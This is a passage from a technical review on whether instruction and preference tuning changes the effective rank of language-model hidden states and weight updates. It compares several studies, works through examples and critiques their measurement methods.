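*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports the comparison with the most models, covering eight matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 73 billion parameters. The main set of 224 prompts consists of 14 questions with one-token answers, each worded in 16 ways. Guda recorded the last token's hidden state and averaged the results over five depths in the network.

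The method splits each hidden state into four parts. It first removes the component along the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. It then divides what is left into the few directions in which the prompts differ most, roughly the next ten, and everything else. Guda calls the first three parts the "prediction interface" and argues that a linear readout needs only a narrow one. The table gives participation ratios for the leading directions and for the remainder.

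| Model | Leading directions, base | Leading directions, tuned | Remainder, base | Remainder, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 8B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 47.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 3.6 | 4.7 | 38.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 5.4 | 3.8 | 60.2 | 33.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 70B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 54.8 | 36.0 |
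| Qwen 72B | 4.9 | 4.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.3 | 54.6 | 42.0 |

Guda emphasises the leading directions. The participation ratio there ranges from 2.89 to 7.21 in base models, so this part of the hidden state was already narrow before tuning. In tuned models it ranges from 3.60 to 5.00. It rose in three base-tuned pairs and fell in five, with no systematic shift.

The remainder is more relevant to rank collapse, and its participation ratio fell in all eight pairs, by 23 per cent on average and by 45 per cent in Gemma 27B. If rises and falls were equally likely and the pairs were independent, the chance of eight falls would be 1 in 256. The pairs aren't fully independent, since several come from the same developer, but the fall is the most consistent sign in these studies that tuned models use fewer directions than their base models.

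Part of the fall could come from the method. Guda uses each model's own spectrum to set how many leading directions to remove, and this number is lower for the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs. Removing fewer leading directions leaves a more uneven remainder. Suppose that 223 eigenvalues fall off as $j^{-1.5}$. The participation ratio of the remainder is about 80 after removing the top 20 and about 65 after removing only the top 14. Removing six fewer directions could therefore lower the ratio by about a fifth even if the spectrum hadn't changed. The typical difference between base and tuned models is probably smaller than six, but we can't say how much of the 23 per cent fall is real without using the same cut-off for both.

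A lower rank on this prompt set could also come partly from ignoring differences that don't affect the answer. Most of the variety in the set comes from rewording, and a model that ignored wording completely would need at most 13 directions to tell the 14 questions apart. Tuning moved the models toward ignoring wording. In the leading directions, different questions became easier to separate in all eight pairs, and the largest effect of paraphrasing dropped from 0.26 standard deviations to 0.063.

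The choice of prompts affected the participation ratio more than tuning did. In ten tuned models, the participation ratio of the leading directions averaged 4.0 on the short-answer questions and 13.6 on 96 openings for stories and other free continuations. The base-model figures cover only the short-answer questions, so they don't show how tuning changes hidden states on open-ended text, which is closer to how people use these models.

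### Later layers and instruction prompts

*SPINAL* (Das, Saha et al., 2026) reports that DPO mainly changes the last blocks of the network, typically layers 21 to 30. Its contraction score, which measures how quickly the tail of a layer's spectrum decays, jumps in these layers after alignment. Das and colleagues interpret this as a contraction into fewer effective directions. A second score, which measures how far the next-token distribution moves from one layer to the next, falls smoothly.

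This need not contradict the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues saw during DPO, because a steeper tail can occur with a higher effective rank. In the earlier example, one direction has a variance of 1,000 and a thousand others have a variance of 1, which gives a flat tail and an effective rank of 63. If tuning removes the dominant direction and the variances of the others become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the tail is much steeper, but the effective rank rises to about 180. The two results may also come from different layers. Li and colleagues measured only the last of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which is outside the range from 21 to 30.

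The effect of tuning can also depend on whether the texts resemble instructions. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar last-token states in each model and counted how many the two models had in common. On 2,048 web texts, the models agreed strongly at corresponding depths throughout the network. On prompts written to test instruction following, agreement was much lower in the later layers.

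Shared neighbours don't measure rank, because swapping hidden states among the texts could give every text new neighbours without changing the spectrum. The Gemma result also comes from a single pair of models. But it does show that a probe corpus of web text can miss most of what instruction tuning changed, so a small change in effective rank on web text would not rule out a larger one on instructions.

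The effect of preference tuning also depends on the method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods, including DPO and PPO (the classic algorithm for RLHF), to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already been through post-training. A linear probe became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones after KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, and worse after DPO in two of the three models. PPO made little difference. Sinha and colleagues link the loss after DPO to a rotation of features that the original and tuned models share. Probe accuracy doesn't measure rank, and rotating some features relative to others could raise or lower the rank.

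ORPO, another of the six methods, adds a preference penalty to SFT. It cut Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Any change in rank in that model would be better evidence of a failed training run than of an effect of alignment, so researchers measuring activations also need to check that the tuned model still works.

### Where the conflicts could come from

The table sets the measurements side by side.

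| Source | Models and tuning | Texts, tokens and layer | Measure | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Tülu 3.1 8B: SFT, DPO, RLVR | Texts not named; last token; last layer | Effective rank | Up in SFT and DPO, down in RLVR |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B: four SFT stages, mostly LoRA in the study | 12,000 prompts with answers; sampled tokens; layer not named | Effective rank ÷ d | 0.74 to 0.58 |
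| Guda | Eight pairs of base and tuned models | 224 short-answer prompts; last token; five depths | Participation ratio of two parts | Leading part: no consistent shift. Remainder: 54.6 to 42.0 |
| Das and colleagues | Several model families: DPO | Layer by layer, strongest in the last blocks | Decay of the spectral tail | Steeper |
| Wolfram and Schein | Gemma-2-9B, base and tuned | Web texts and instruction prompts; last token; all layers | Shared nearest neighbours | Little on web text, large in late layers on instructions |
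| Sinha and colleagues | Three 3–4B models: six preference methods with LoRA | Preferred and rejected answers; last token; all layers | Linear probe for preferred answers | Better after KTO, worse after DPO in two models |

The results conflict most on general SFT, where Li and colleagues found a rise and Liu and colleagues found a fall from 0.74 to 0.71. The formula can't explain the disagreement, because both groups use the same one and dividing by d doesn't change whether the value rises or falls within one model.

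Two correct measurements of the same model could disagree about whether tuning lowers or raises rank because they use different token positions. For example, hidden states might have equal variance in 300 directions before tuning, of which 100 distinguish one text from another and 200 distinguish tokens within a text. Tuning might then give answers a more uniform style, which cuts the second group to 100, but also separate the texts better, which raises the first group to 150. A matrix of all tokens would show a fall from 300 directions to 250. If every text ends in the same token, so that the last-token states vary only between texts, a matrix of those states would show a rise from 100 to 150.

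The choice of texts and layers could matter just as much. Liu and colleagues used prompts with answers, the kind of text on which the Gemma models differed, and found that changes varied with depth. The models were also tuned differently. Tülu's SFT trained a larger model on a broad mixture of prompts, while the small Qwen model was tuned with LoRA adapters. With this many differences between two studies, we can't tell from the published numbers which one reversed the result.

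The two studies' DPO results may differ because of the layer measured or the formula used, as the example with a steeper tail shows. The training objective is unlikely to explain the difference because both studies used the same one, though their preference data and the strength of the penalty may have differed.

The training objective matters most when comparing finished models. The tuned models that Guda measured had been through their developers' full post-training. If their rank rose in some stages and fell in others, as it did in Tülu 3.1, it could have risen during preference tuning even though the final value was lower.

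### Does alignment tuning lower effective rank?

Activation measurements have not found a general collapse of rank in aligned models. The one study that tracked effective rank through a preference-tuning stage found that it rose, and the clearest fall in the same model came from training on checkable answers. Repeated SFT on specialised data lowered effective rank in one small model, and finished instruction-tuned models had a lower participation ratio in the part of the hidden state outside the leading directions. Neither result isolates the effect of human preferences, and none of the studies measured effective rank before and after RLHF with a learned reward model.

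The falls with published averages or stage values are also moderate, at 22 and 23 per cent, which is far from a collapse into a handful of directions. These figures pool many kinds of prompt, so a narrower collapse, for example among refusals alone, remains possible.

Researchers could use the released Tülu checkpoints to resolve much of the disagreement over SFT. They would run web text and prompts with answers through the model before and after SFT, and compute the effective rank of last-token and all-token states at every layer. If the last-token value rises while the all-token value falls, the two published results describe different matrices and don't conflict. If both rise everywhere, the fall in the small Qwen model more likely came from its size, its LoRA adapters or its narrower tuning data.

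## Why the rank of a weight update is a different question

The rank of a weight update, the rank of the tuned weights and the rank of the hidden states can each change without the others changing. Many studies of tuning report the rank of weights because weights are easier to measure than activations. A researcher can subtract one checkpoint from another and compute the singular values of the difference, without choosing input texts or token positions. Some of these studies draw conclusions about how deeply tuning changes a model, even though the rank of weights does not determine the rank of the hidden states.

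### What a rank-one update does to one layer

Consider a linear layer that turns an input x into y = Wx, where the inputs have covariance C. Suppose that tuning adds the rank-one update $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$. The new output is

$$y' = Wx + u\,(v \cdot x).$$

Every output shifts along the same vector u, by an amount that depends on how far the input extends along v. The covariance of the outputs becomes

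$$C' = WCW^{\top} + (WCv)u^{\top} + u(WCv)^{\top} + (v^{\top}Cv)\,uu^{\top}.$$

The first term is the old covariance. The other three depend on how the inputs vary along v, and they vanish if the inputs don't vary along v.

For example, suppose W is the identity, so outputs initially equal inputs. The inputs have variances of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along five directions. Along a sixth, every input has the value 3, so the variance is zero.

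| Rank-one update | Output variances | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.41 | 2.50 |
| Double the strong direction | 24, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| Double one weak direction | 6, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| Add one vector to every output | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.41 | 2.50 |

The update that doubles a direction has both u and v pointing along it. The update that shifts every output equally has v pointing along the constant sixth direction, so v · x is always 3 and each output moves by 3u. All three updates have rank exactly 1 by every formula, but one lowers the effective rank of the outputs, one raises it and one leaves it unchanged.

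A full-rank update can also leave the effective rank of the activations unchanged. Multiplying every weight in this layer by 1.1 is an update of 0.1W, which has the same rank as W but only rescales the outputs. In a real network, later layers and nonlinear steps can amplify or cancel one layer's changes, so the rank of the update doesn't determine the effective rank of the activations.

### A noise baseline for updates

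The rank of an update is also hard to interpret in itself, because by one measure an SFT update looks almost like noise. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and counted the singular values of each weight update that were at least 1 per cent of the largest. On average, the count was 97 per cent of the maximum. It was 99.6 per cent for the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise.

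Stable rank, computed from the same singular values, gives a very different result. It was 0.097 of the maximum for the SFT update and 0.436 for noise, which is 4.5 times as high. The strongest direction held 4.2 per cent of the SFT update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), compared with 0.6 per cent for noise.

The table gives Altaf's values for Qwen2.5-0.5B as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices. The entropy rank is the version computed from singular values.

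| Matrix | Count above 1% | Entropy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Python code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
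| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.304 | 0.055 |

The measures disagree because the updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail holds most of the energy. Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 per cent of the largest singular value lowers the count to 79 per cent for the SFT update and 96 per cent for noise.

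Without a baseline, even noise can look concentrated. The stable rank of a random matrix with m rows and n columns is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

For a matrix of 896 by 896, one of the shapes in this model, that is 224, only a quarter of the maximum.

However, a rank below that of random noise is not distinctive, because the pretrained weights and the difference between two unrelated models are also well below it. Altaf discovered this when comparing the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so neither could have been fine-tuned from the other. The SFT model's actual base was a checkpoint that the developers had published only as a side branch. The difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the real SFT update's 0.080, so the rank did not reveal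 the mistake.

### Do preferences leave a mark on the shape?

To test whether the concentration is related to alignment, Altaf compared SFT with training on Wikipedia articles, Python code and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. Each run used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens. On Qwen, the stable ranks for SFT, Wikipedia and code were within 0.005 of one another. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the data mattered more, but SFT (0.025) still fell between Wikipedia (0.020) and code (0.034).

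The scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21 per cent of the update's energy. A model can learn little from such text beyond how often each word occurs, and Altaf suspected that the update mainly pushed the model towards frequent words. But word frequency doesn't explain why scrambled text stood out, because the top directions of the SFT and code updates also lined up with it in late layers. A concentrated update is therefore not a sign that the model has learned something coherent.

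Altaf used a stricter control for preference tuning. Starting from the SFT model, he ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run with the "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the chosen answer 65 per cent of the time, and the control 51 per cent, which is chance. Yet the two updates were equal in size and almost equal in stable rank (0.053 and 0.055), so the preferences probably did not make the DPO update concentrated.

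The preferences did affect which way the weights moved. Altaf repeated the real DPO run with a new seed and a new sample of pairs. The cosine similarity between the two real updates was 0.084, but only 0.001 between the new one and the control. Comparing the updates' leading directions without regard to sign did not reveal this difference, presumably because swapping a pair's labels reverses the direction in which it pushes the weights. Rank cannot reveal such a reversal either, since an update and its negative have identical singular values. The experiment covers one small model that learned the preferences only modestly, so a stronger run might still give the update a distinctive shape.

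Larger, released models show the same pattern of a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. Altaf measured thirteen pairs of checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. In all of them, the count was 91 to 99 per cent and stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. Specialist models for mathematics and code did not differ consistently from instruction-tuned ones. At 0.5 billion parameters, the code specialist's update was more concentrated than the instruct model's, but at 1.5 billion it was less concentrated.

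### When the update is mostly rounding

Developers usually release checkpoints in bf16, which rounds each weight to limited precision. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If tuning moves the weight by 0.00003, the stored value may stay the same or jump by the full 0.00012. Subtracting two such checkpoints therefore gives the real update plus a matrix of rounding errors. These errors are small and scattered, so they add many weak directions, which inflates any measure that counts directions.

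Preference tuning is especially vulnerable to rounding error because it changes the weights so little. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT update is 9.8 per cent of the size of the weights, but the DPO update is 0.4 per cent and the reinforcement learning update 0.3 per cent. Altaf found that 39 per cent of the entries in the DPO update and 52 per cent in the reinforcement learning update were exactly zero, because the checkpoints before and after tuning stored the same number. Altaf then simulated the rounding errors and found that 13 per cent of the directions in the DPO update and 3 per cent in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. Counting singular values would put both updates at more than 90 per cent of full rank.

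Training in bf16 causes a related problem, since it can discard each small step before the steps add up. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16, between 77 and 98 per cent of the weights never changed. Altaf repeated everything with 32-bit weights. Anyone measuring an update should report how many of its entries are exactly zero and, for preference tuning, keep 32-bit checkpoints if possible.

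### Does an unchanged weight rank make tuning superficial?

Some researchers compare the full weight matrices before and after tuning instead of the difference between them. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to answer in. The study computes the entropy rank from the singular values of base and instruct models in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

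The ranks barely changed in either model family. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rank of the matrix that computes attention queries went from 2,629 to 2,630. Wu and colleagues infer that tuning largely preserves the directions in which the pretrained weights operate, and so retains the knowledge stored in them. The result fits other evidence they cite, such as the finding that instruct models often solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts.

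They also used this idea to build Timber, a method that splits the weight update at its effective rank, keeps the stronger directions and shrinks the rest. This moves the instruct model slightly back towards its base. The average score over five benchmarks rose for all seven models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

The measurement is sound, but it doesn't support the inference, because a weight matrix can keep all its singular values while its directions change completely, just as a set of hidden states can when rotated. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in a matrix would very probably ruin the model without changing the matrix's effective rank.

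Altaf tested the inference on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models in the Timber study. Real post-training changed the effective rank of its weights by 0.13 per cent. Altaf then added random noise of the same size as the real update to each of the base model's attention and MLP matrices. The noise changed the effective rank by 0.5 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. Noise with the same singular values as the real update did as much damage. Many of the damaged model's answers hit the length limit, but only 7 to 8 per cent of the finished ones were right.

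Any update of this size therefore leaves the effective rank almost unchanged, whether it improves the model or wrecks it. Across seven pairs of models, noise changed the rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real update did, so the real update has some structure that noise lacks. But the effective rank of the weights can't settle whether post-training is deep.

Altaf's attempt to reproduce Timber's benefits is less conclusive. On Qwen3-0.6B, the method keeps 98.9 per cent of the update's energy at full strength, so it changes very little. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 62.3 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Wu and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.7 to 28.8 per cent. Altaf's three versions scored at most 26.9 per cent, compared with 25.9 without the edit. The two evaluations used different prompts and length limits, and Altaf tested only this model, without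 its extended reasoning mode.

Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points, which suggests that the effective-rank cut-off added nothing there. But the same shrinking probably lowered average accuracy on GPQA, and Wu and colleagues found that uniform shrinking hurt Llama 3.2 1B unless it was very slight. How much of an update to keep seems to depend on the model and the task.

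### Where the useful change goes

If tuning leaves the singular values almost alone, the improvement must come from somewhere else in the weights. To locate it, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 chains of open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A singular value decomposition describes a weight matrix as a set of routes, each of which takes one input direction $b_i$ to one output direction $a_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. For a small update, each strength changes by approximately

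$$\sigma_i' - \sigma_i \approx a_i^{\top}\,\Delta W\, b_i.$$

Qi and colleagues call this part of the update the diagonal. The rest either sends an input direction to a different output direction or uses directions outside the original routes. To a first approximation, only the diagonal affects the effective rank of the weights.

The singular values of the weights were nearly the same before and after each of 29 tuning steps. Even when SFT had changed the weights of Qwen3-8B by 29 per cent, the cosine similarity between the old and new values was 0.9999. That figure mostly reflects the largest values, but stable rank changed little either. In MiMo-7B, the average stable rank was 178.5 for the base weights, 382.1 for the SFT update and 184.3 for the tuned weights. An update can therefore have twice the stable rank of the weights without changing theirs much.

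Qi and colleagues then removed the diagonal from each update and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where tuning had clearly helped, this changed the score by no more than 4.3 points. The exception was a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Without the diagonal, its score fell from 49.2 to 28.9 per cent, and it used the word "Wait" almost four times as often, repeatedly changing its approach without reaching an answer.

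The 24 successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the diagonal usually held about 1 per cent of the update's energy or less. Qi and colleagues confirmed that deleting random parts of the same size also did no harm. Only two updates had a large diagonal. In Qwen3-8B, removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it by 15.2, so the diagonal was unimportant there. In the model trained on R1's outputs, removing the diagonal did more harm than removing a random part. In general, most of the gain survives without the diagonal, so a measure based on singular values will miss most of the gain. A stable weight rank also reveals little about the activations, whose effective rank Li and colleagues saw rise and fall between tuning stages.

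The DPO and reinforcement learning steps that followed SFT changed the weights by only 0.03 to 0.7 per cent, the range in which Altaf found that rounding could dominate. The low stable ranks of these updates, mostly between 11 and 30, should therefore be read with caution.

### A strong head and a lasting tail

If preference tuning caused a collapse, the update would use fewer and fewer directions as training went on. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, looked for this in LoRA updates with a maximum rank of 64. In their main run, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median entropy rank on singular values fell from 43.57 at step 31 to 41.48 at step 93, then rose slightly to end at 42.03. Meanwhile, the largest singular value grew from about 0.0014 to 0.0170. The same pattern, a few large singular values and a persistent tail of smaller ones, appeared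 in all 12 combinations of model, training method and data they tried, including both DPO and reinforcement learning.

Effective rank fell by only 4 per cent while the top singular value rose twelvefold, because this version of entropy rank gives so much weight to the tail of small singular values. The plotted singular values are therefore better evidence that the tail persists than the nearly constant rank is.

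Zhang and colleagues also tested what each part does. They trained two DPO adapters on artificial tasks with checkable answers. The training favoured short, direct problems for one adapter and problems that need several steps for the other. They then split each finished update into its 16 strongest directions (the head) and the remaining 48 (the tail), and loaded each part separately into the base model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems like those in training, on unfamiliar problems and on problems designed to expose shortcuts, all in their standard wording.

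| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Shortcut traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Direct, full update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 |
| Direct, head only | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 |
| Direct, tail only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| Several steps, full update | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Several steps, head only | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Several steps, tail only | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

The tail alone has almost no effect, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head accounts for the main change in behaviour. When they combined the head of one adapter with the tail of the other, the result behaved most like the source of the head. But the head alone doesn't reproduce the tuned model's performance. On familiar problems it does far worse than the base model, although adding the tail makes it better than the base. The effects of the two parts are not additive, so removing a direction with little energy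 may still harm the model.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the head or only the tail after every training step. Head-only training recovered some of the gain on familiar problems, and tail-only training recovered none. The tail-only average scores matched the base model's to four decimal places, which is suspicious. A LoRA direction stops learning once both of its factors are zero, because the gradient of each factor is proportional to the other. Tail-only training deleted 16 of 64 directions after every step, so it could have emptied the adapter after four steps and left nothing to train. If that happened, the experiment can't show whether a tail can learn. Head-only training resembles ordinary LoRA with a rank of 16, so an ordinary run at that rank would show whether the missing tail or the repeated cutting limited its gains.

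Zhang and colleagues suggest that consistent preference data helps to create the head. As evidence, they report that performance dropped badly when they paired prompts with answers to other prompts, but they did not measure the spectra of the resulting updates. Altaf swapped half of the preference labels, which removed the preference signal but left the shape of the update intact. This counts against the suggestion, although the two kinds of corruption differ because swapping labels still leaves each answer with its own prompt.

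### DPO as a shift in one direction

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the most extreme claim about rank. They argue that DPO acts as a nearly rank-one shift and teaches a model to behave as if aligned without changing what it believes. They call this "rank collapse" and measured it in hidden states, although the phrase can suggest that they measured weight updates. They ran the same prompts through a model before and after DPO, subtracted the old final hidden state from the new one, and stacked the differences into a matrix. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the differences for individual prompts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average.

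This can be true even when the weight update has a high rank, as it did in Altaf's DPO runs. It also does not imply that the activations collapse. As in the one-layer example, shifting every state equally leaves the effective rank unchanged, while shifting them unequally can raise or lower it.

Even the differences are not strictly "rank one". A cosine of 0.94 with the average direction leaves 12 per cent of the squared length outside it. If the second singular value is below a tenth of the first, every other direction has less than 1 per cent of the first's energy, so the remainder must be spread over more than a dozen directions. These could contain whatever DPO changed for particular kinds of prompt.

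Raina and colleagues offer evidence that the shared shift affects behaviour. Subtracting the average shift from the tuned model's hidden states brought its alignment scores close to those of the base model, and adding a preference vector to the base model's states improved its scores up to a point. Their theoretical argument is weaker. It starts from the difference between the output vectors of a preferred and a rejected token, which varies between pairs of tokens, so it doesn't explain why all prompts should move in one direction.

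A simpler explanation is that the hidden states were similar to begin with. A large random weight update roughly preserves the angles between its inputs. If the inputs to a layer have an average cosine similarity of 0.88, even a random full-rank update will change the outputs in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.94 between each change and the average change. Ethayarajh measured similarities close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. To show that the common direction comes from DPO, Raina and colleagues would therefore need to repeat their measurement with random updates of the same size.

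## The argument that collapse means lost capability

If a model's hidden states use fewer directions after tuning, it seems natural to conclude that the model can do less. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tuning lowers the effective rank of the hidden states.
2. The variance that disappears carried information.
3. The model needs that information, either for tasks it can already do or for learning new ones.
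4. The tuned model is therefore less capable than its starting checkpoint.

The first premise, that alignment lowers effective rank, is true of only some models. Effective rank fell over four rounds of SFT in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Tülu 3.1 it rose during SFT and DPO and fell only during RLVR. The second premise, that a lower effective rank means something was lost, can also fail, because effective rank drops when one direction grows stronger, even if nothing is removed. How often this matters depends on what the weaker directions contain.

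### What the weak directions carry

Li and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from the hidden states of six pretrained models. They removed either the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance, or all directions except those. They tested the models on SciQ, a set of science exam questions with four options each, where guessing gets about 25 per cent right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

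| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6 | 20.2 | 32.7 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3 | 19.9 | 32.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0 | 15.5 | 30.8 | 96.6 | 97.0 |

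Removing the strongest directions never lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. Keeping only the strongest ten left every model scoring below chance, and keeping 50 left them barely above it. The weaker directions together carry nearly everything these models need to answer the questions, so the capability argument can't be dismissed by calling those directions noise.

But the experiment is much harsher than anything tuning has done to a model. OLMo-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so keeping ten deletes 99.8 per cent of them. The largest reported fall over separate SFT stages, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, left an effective rank of 891. Tuning also only weakens directions, whereas this experiment erases them. Ten weak directions on their own would very probably do no better than ten strong ones. If so, the result shows that ten directions are too few, not that weak directions matter more than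 strong ones.

The same table also suggests that effective rank is a poor measure of capability. Suppose that ten directions have a variance of 100 each and a thousand others have a variance of 1 each. The effective rank is 200. Deleting the top ten directions raises it fivefold, to 1,000, but if the SciQ results carry over, the model's accuracy in answering questions would hardly change.

During pretraining, SciQ accuracy tended to be higher when effective rank was lower. Li and colleagues found correlations between the two of −0.62 to −0.89 across the checkpoints of five Pythia models and OLMo-2 1B. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, most of the improvement came in a phase when rank was falling. Defenders of the argument can reply that longer training drives both trends, and that the models might have improved even more with a higher rank. That is a fair objection to the claim that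 compression helps, but these models still gained ability while their effective rank fell, which contradicts the general rule that a model loses ability when its rank falls.

### Rank and performance in 108 small models

Separating rank from the other things that change during training requires many models trained in controlled ways. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 18 variants at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data. They then tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar text, after fine-tuning and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

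Models whose unembedding matrix had a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss on familiar text, with a correlation of −0.70. This seems to support the argument, but training settings affect both effective rank and loss. As batch size increased, for example, effective rank rose, while loss fell and then rose again. The table shows the correlations that remain after accounting for model size and training settings. A negative number means that models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

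| Loss measured on | Unembedding matrix | Final hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Unfamiliar text (program code) | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mathematical web pages, after fine-tuning on them | −0.18 | −0.31* |
| Familiar text, after that fine-tuning (forgetting) | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Familiar text, after quantization | −0.21* | −0.07 |

Most of the link between collapse and lost capability disappears. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that effective rank mainly reflects how a model was trained and can't reliably predict performance, fine-tuning results or forgetting. The models with the lowest weight decay had the most collapsed unembedding matrices, yet they tended to do best after fine-tuning.

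Quantization is the clearest exception. Some of the 4-million-parameter models performed well with an extremely low effective rank, but got much worse when their weights were stored with fewer bits. They may have relied on directions with small singular values that rounding erased. A collapsed matrix can therefore be fragile even when the model scores well on ordinary tests.

The other exception deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it concerns hidden states, which are what the argument is about. A higher effective rank in the hidden states went with better fine-tuning on mathematical text. Adding effective rank to model size, compute and data also improved predictions of fine-tuning loss, explaining another 3 per cent of the variation for mathematics and 7 per cent for Python code. These effects are small and the study made many comparisons, but they are in the direction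 the argument predicts.

Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined a case in which earlier researchers had blamed low rank for declining performance. The smallest Pythia models get worse late in pretraining, just as the effective rank of their unembedding matrix drops. A new 14-million-parameter model, trained to match Pythia-14M in almost every respect, showed neither problem. Another version, trained with less data and smaller batches, ended up with a low effective rank but didn't get worse. Its rank declined gradually, whereas Pythia's fell abruptly, so a sudden drop may be a better warning sign than a low value.

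None of the 108 models had alignment tuning, and all were tiny by current standards. The rank of the unembedding matrix correlated significantly with loss only at the largest size (−0.48 across 18 models). Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that their batch sizes were too large for the smaller models, which could have hidden a link there. We can't assume that the relationship stays weak in models a hundred times larger.

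### Rank and the ability to keep learning

The second half of the third premise is that a narrowed model will struggle to learn new things. This idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a network's training targets keep changing as the agent improves. In 2021, Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported that the features of such networks lost rank during training, and that this loss was associated with worse performance. A year later, Clare Lyle and colleagues found that networks trained on a sequence of targets became worse at fitting new ones, and also linked the problem to falling feature rank. Researchers now call this decline in the ability to learn "loss of plasticity".

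*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) also reports that an agent learning several Atari games at once had its scores collapse as the effective rank of a hidden layer declined. But another problem in training, such as conflicting updates from different games, could have caused both declines.

The evidence is less clear-cut in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, though this happened later in larger models. Three small models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed from the start.

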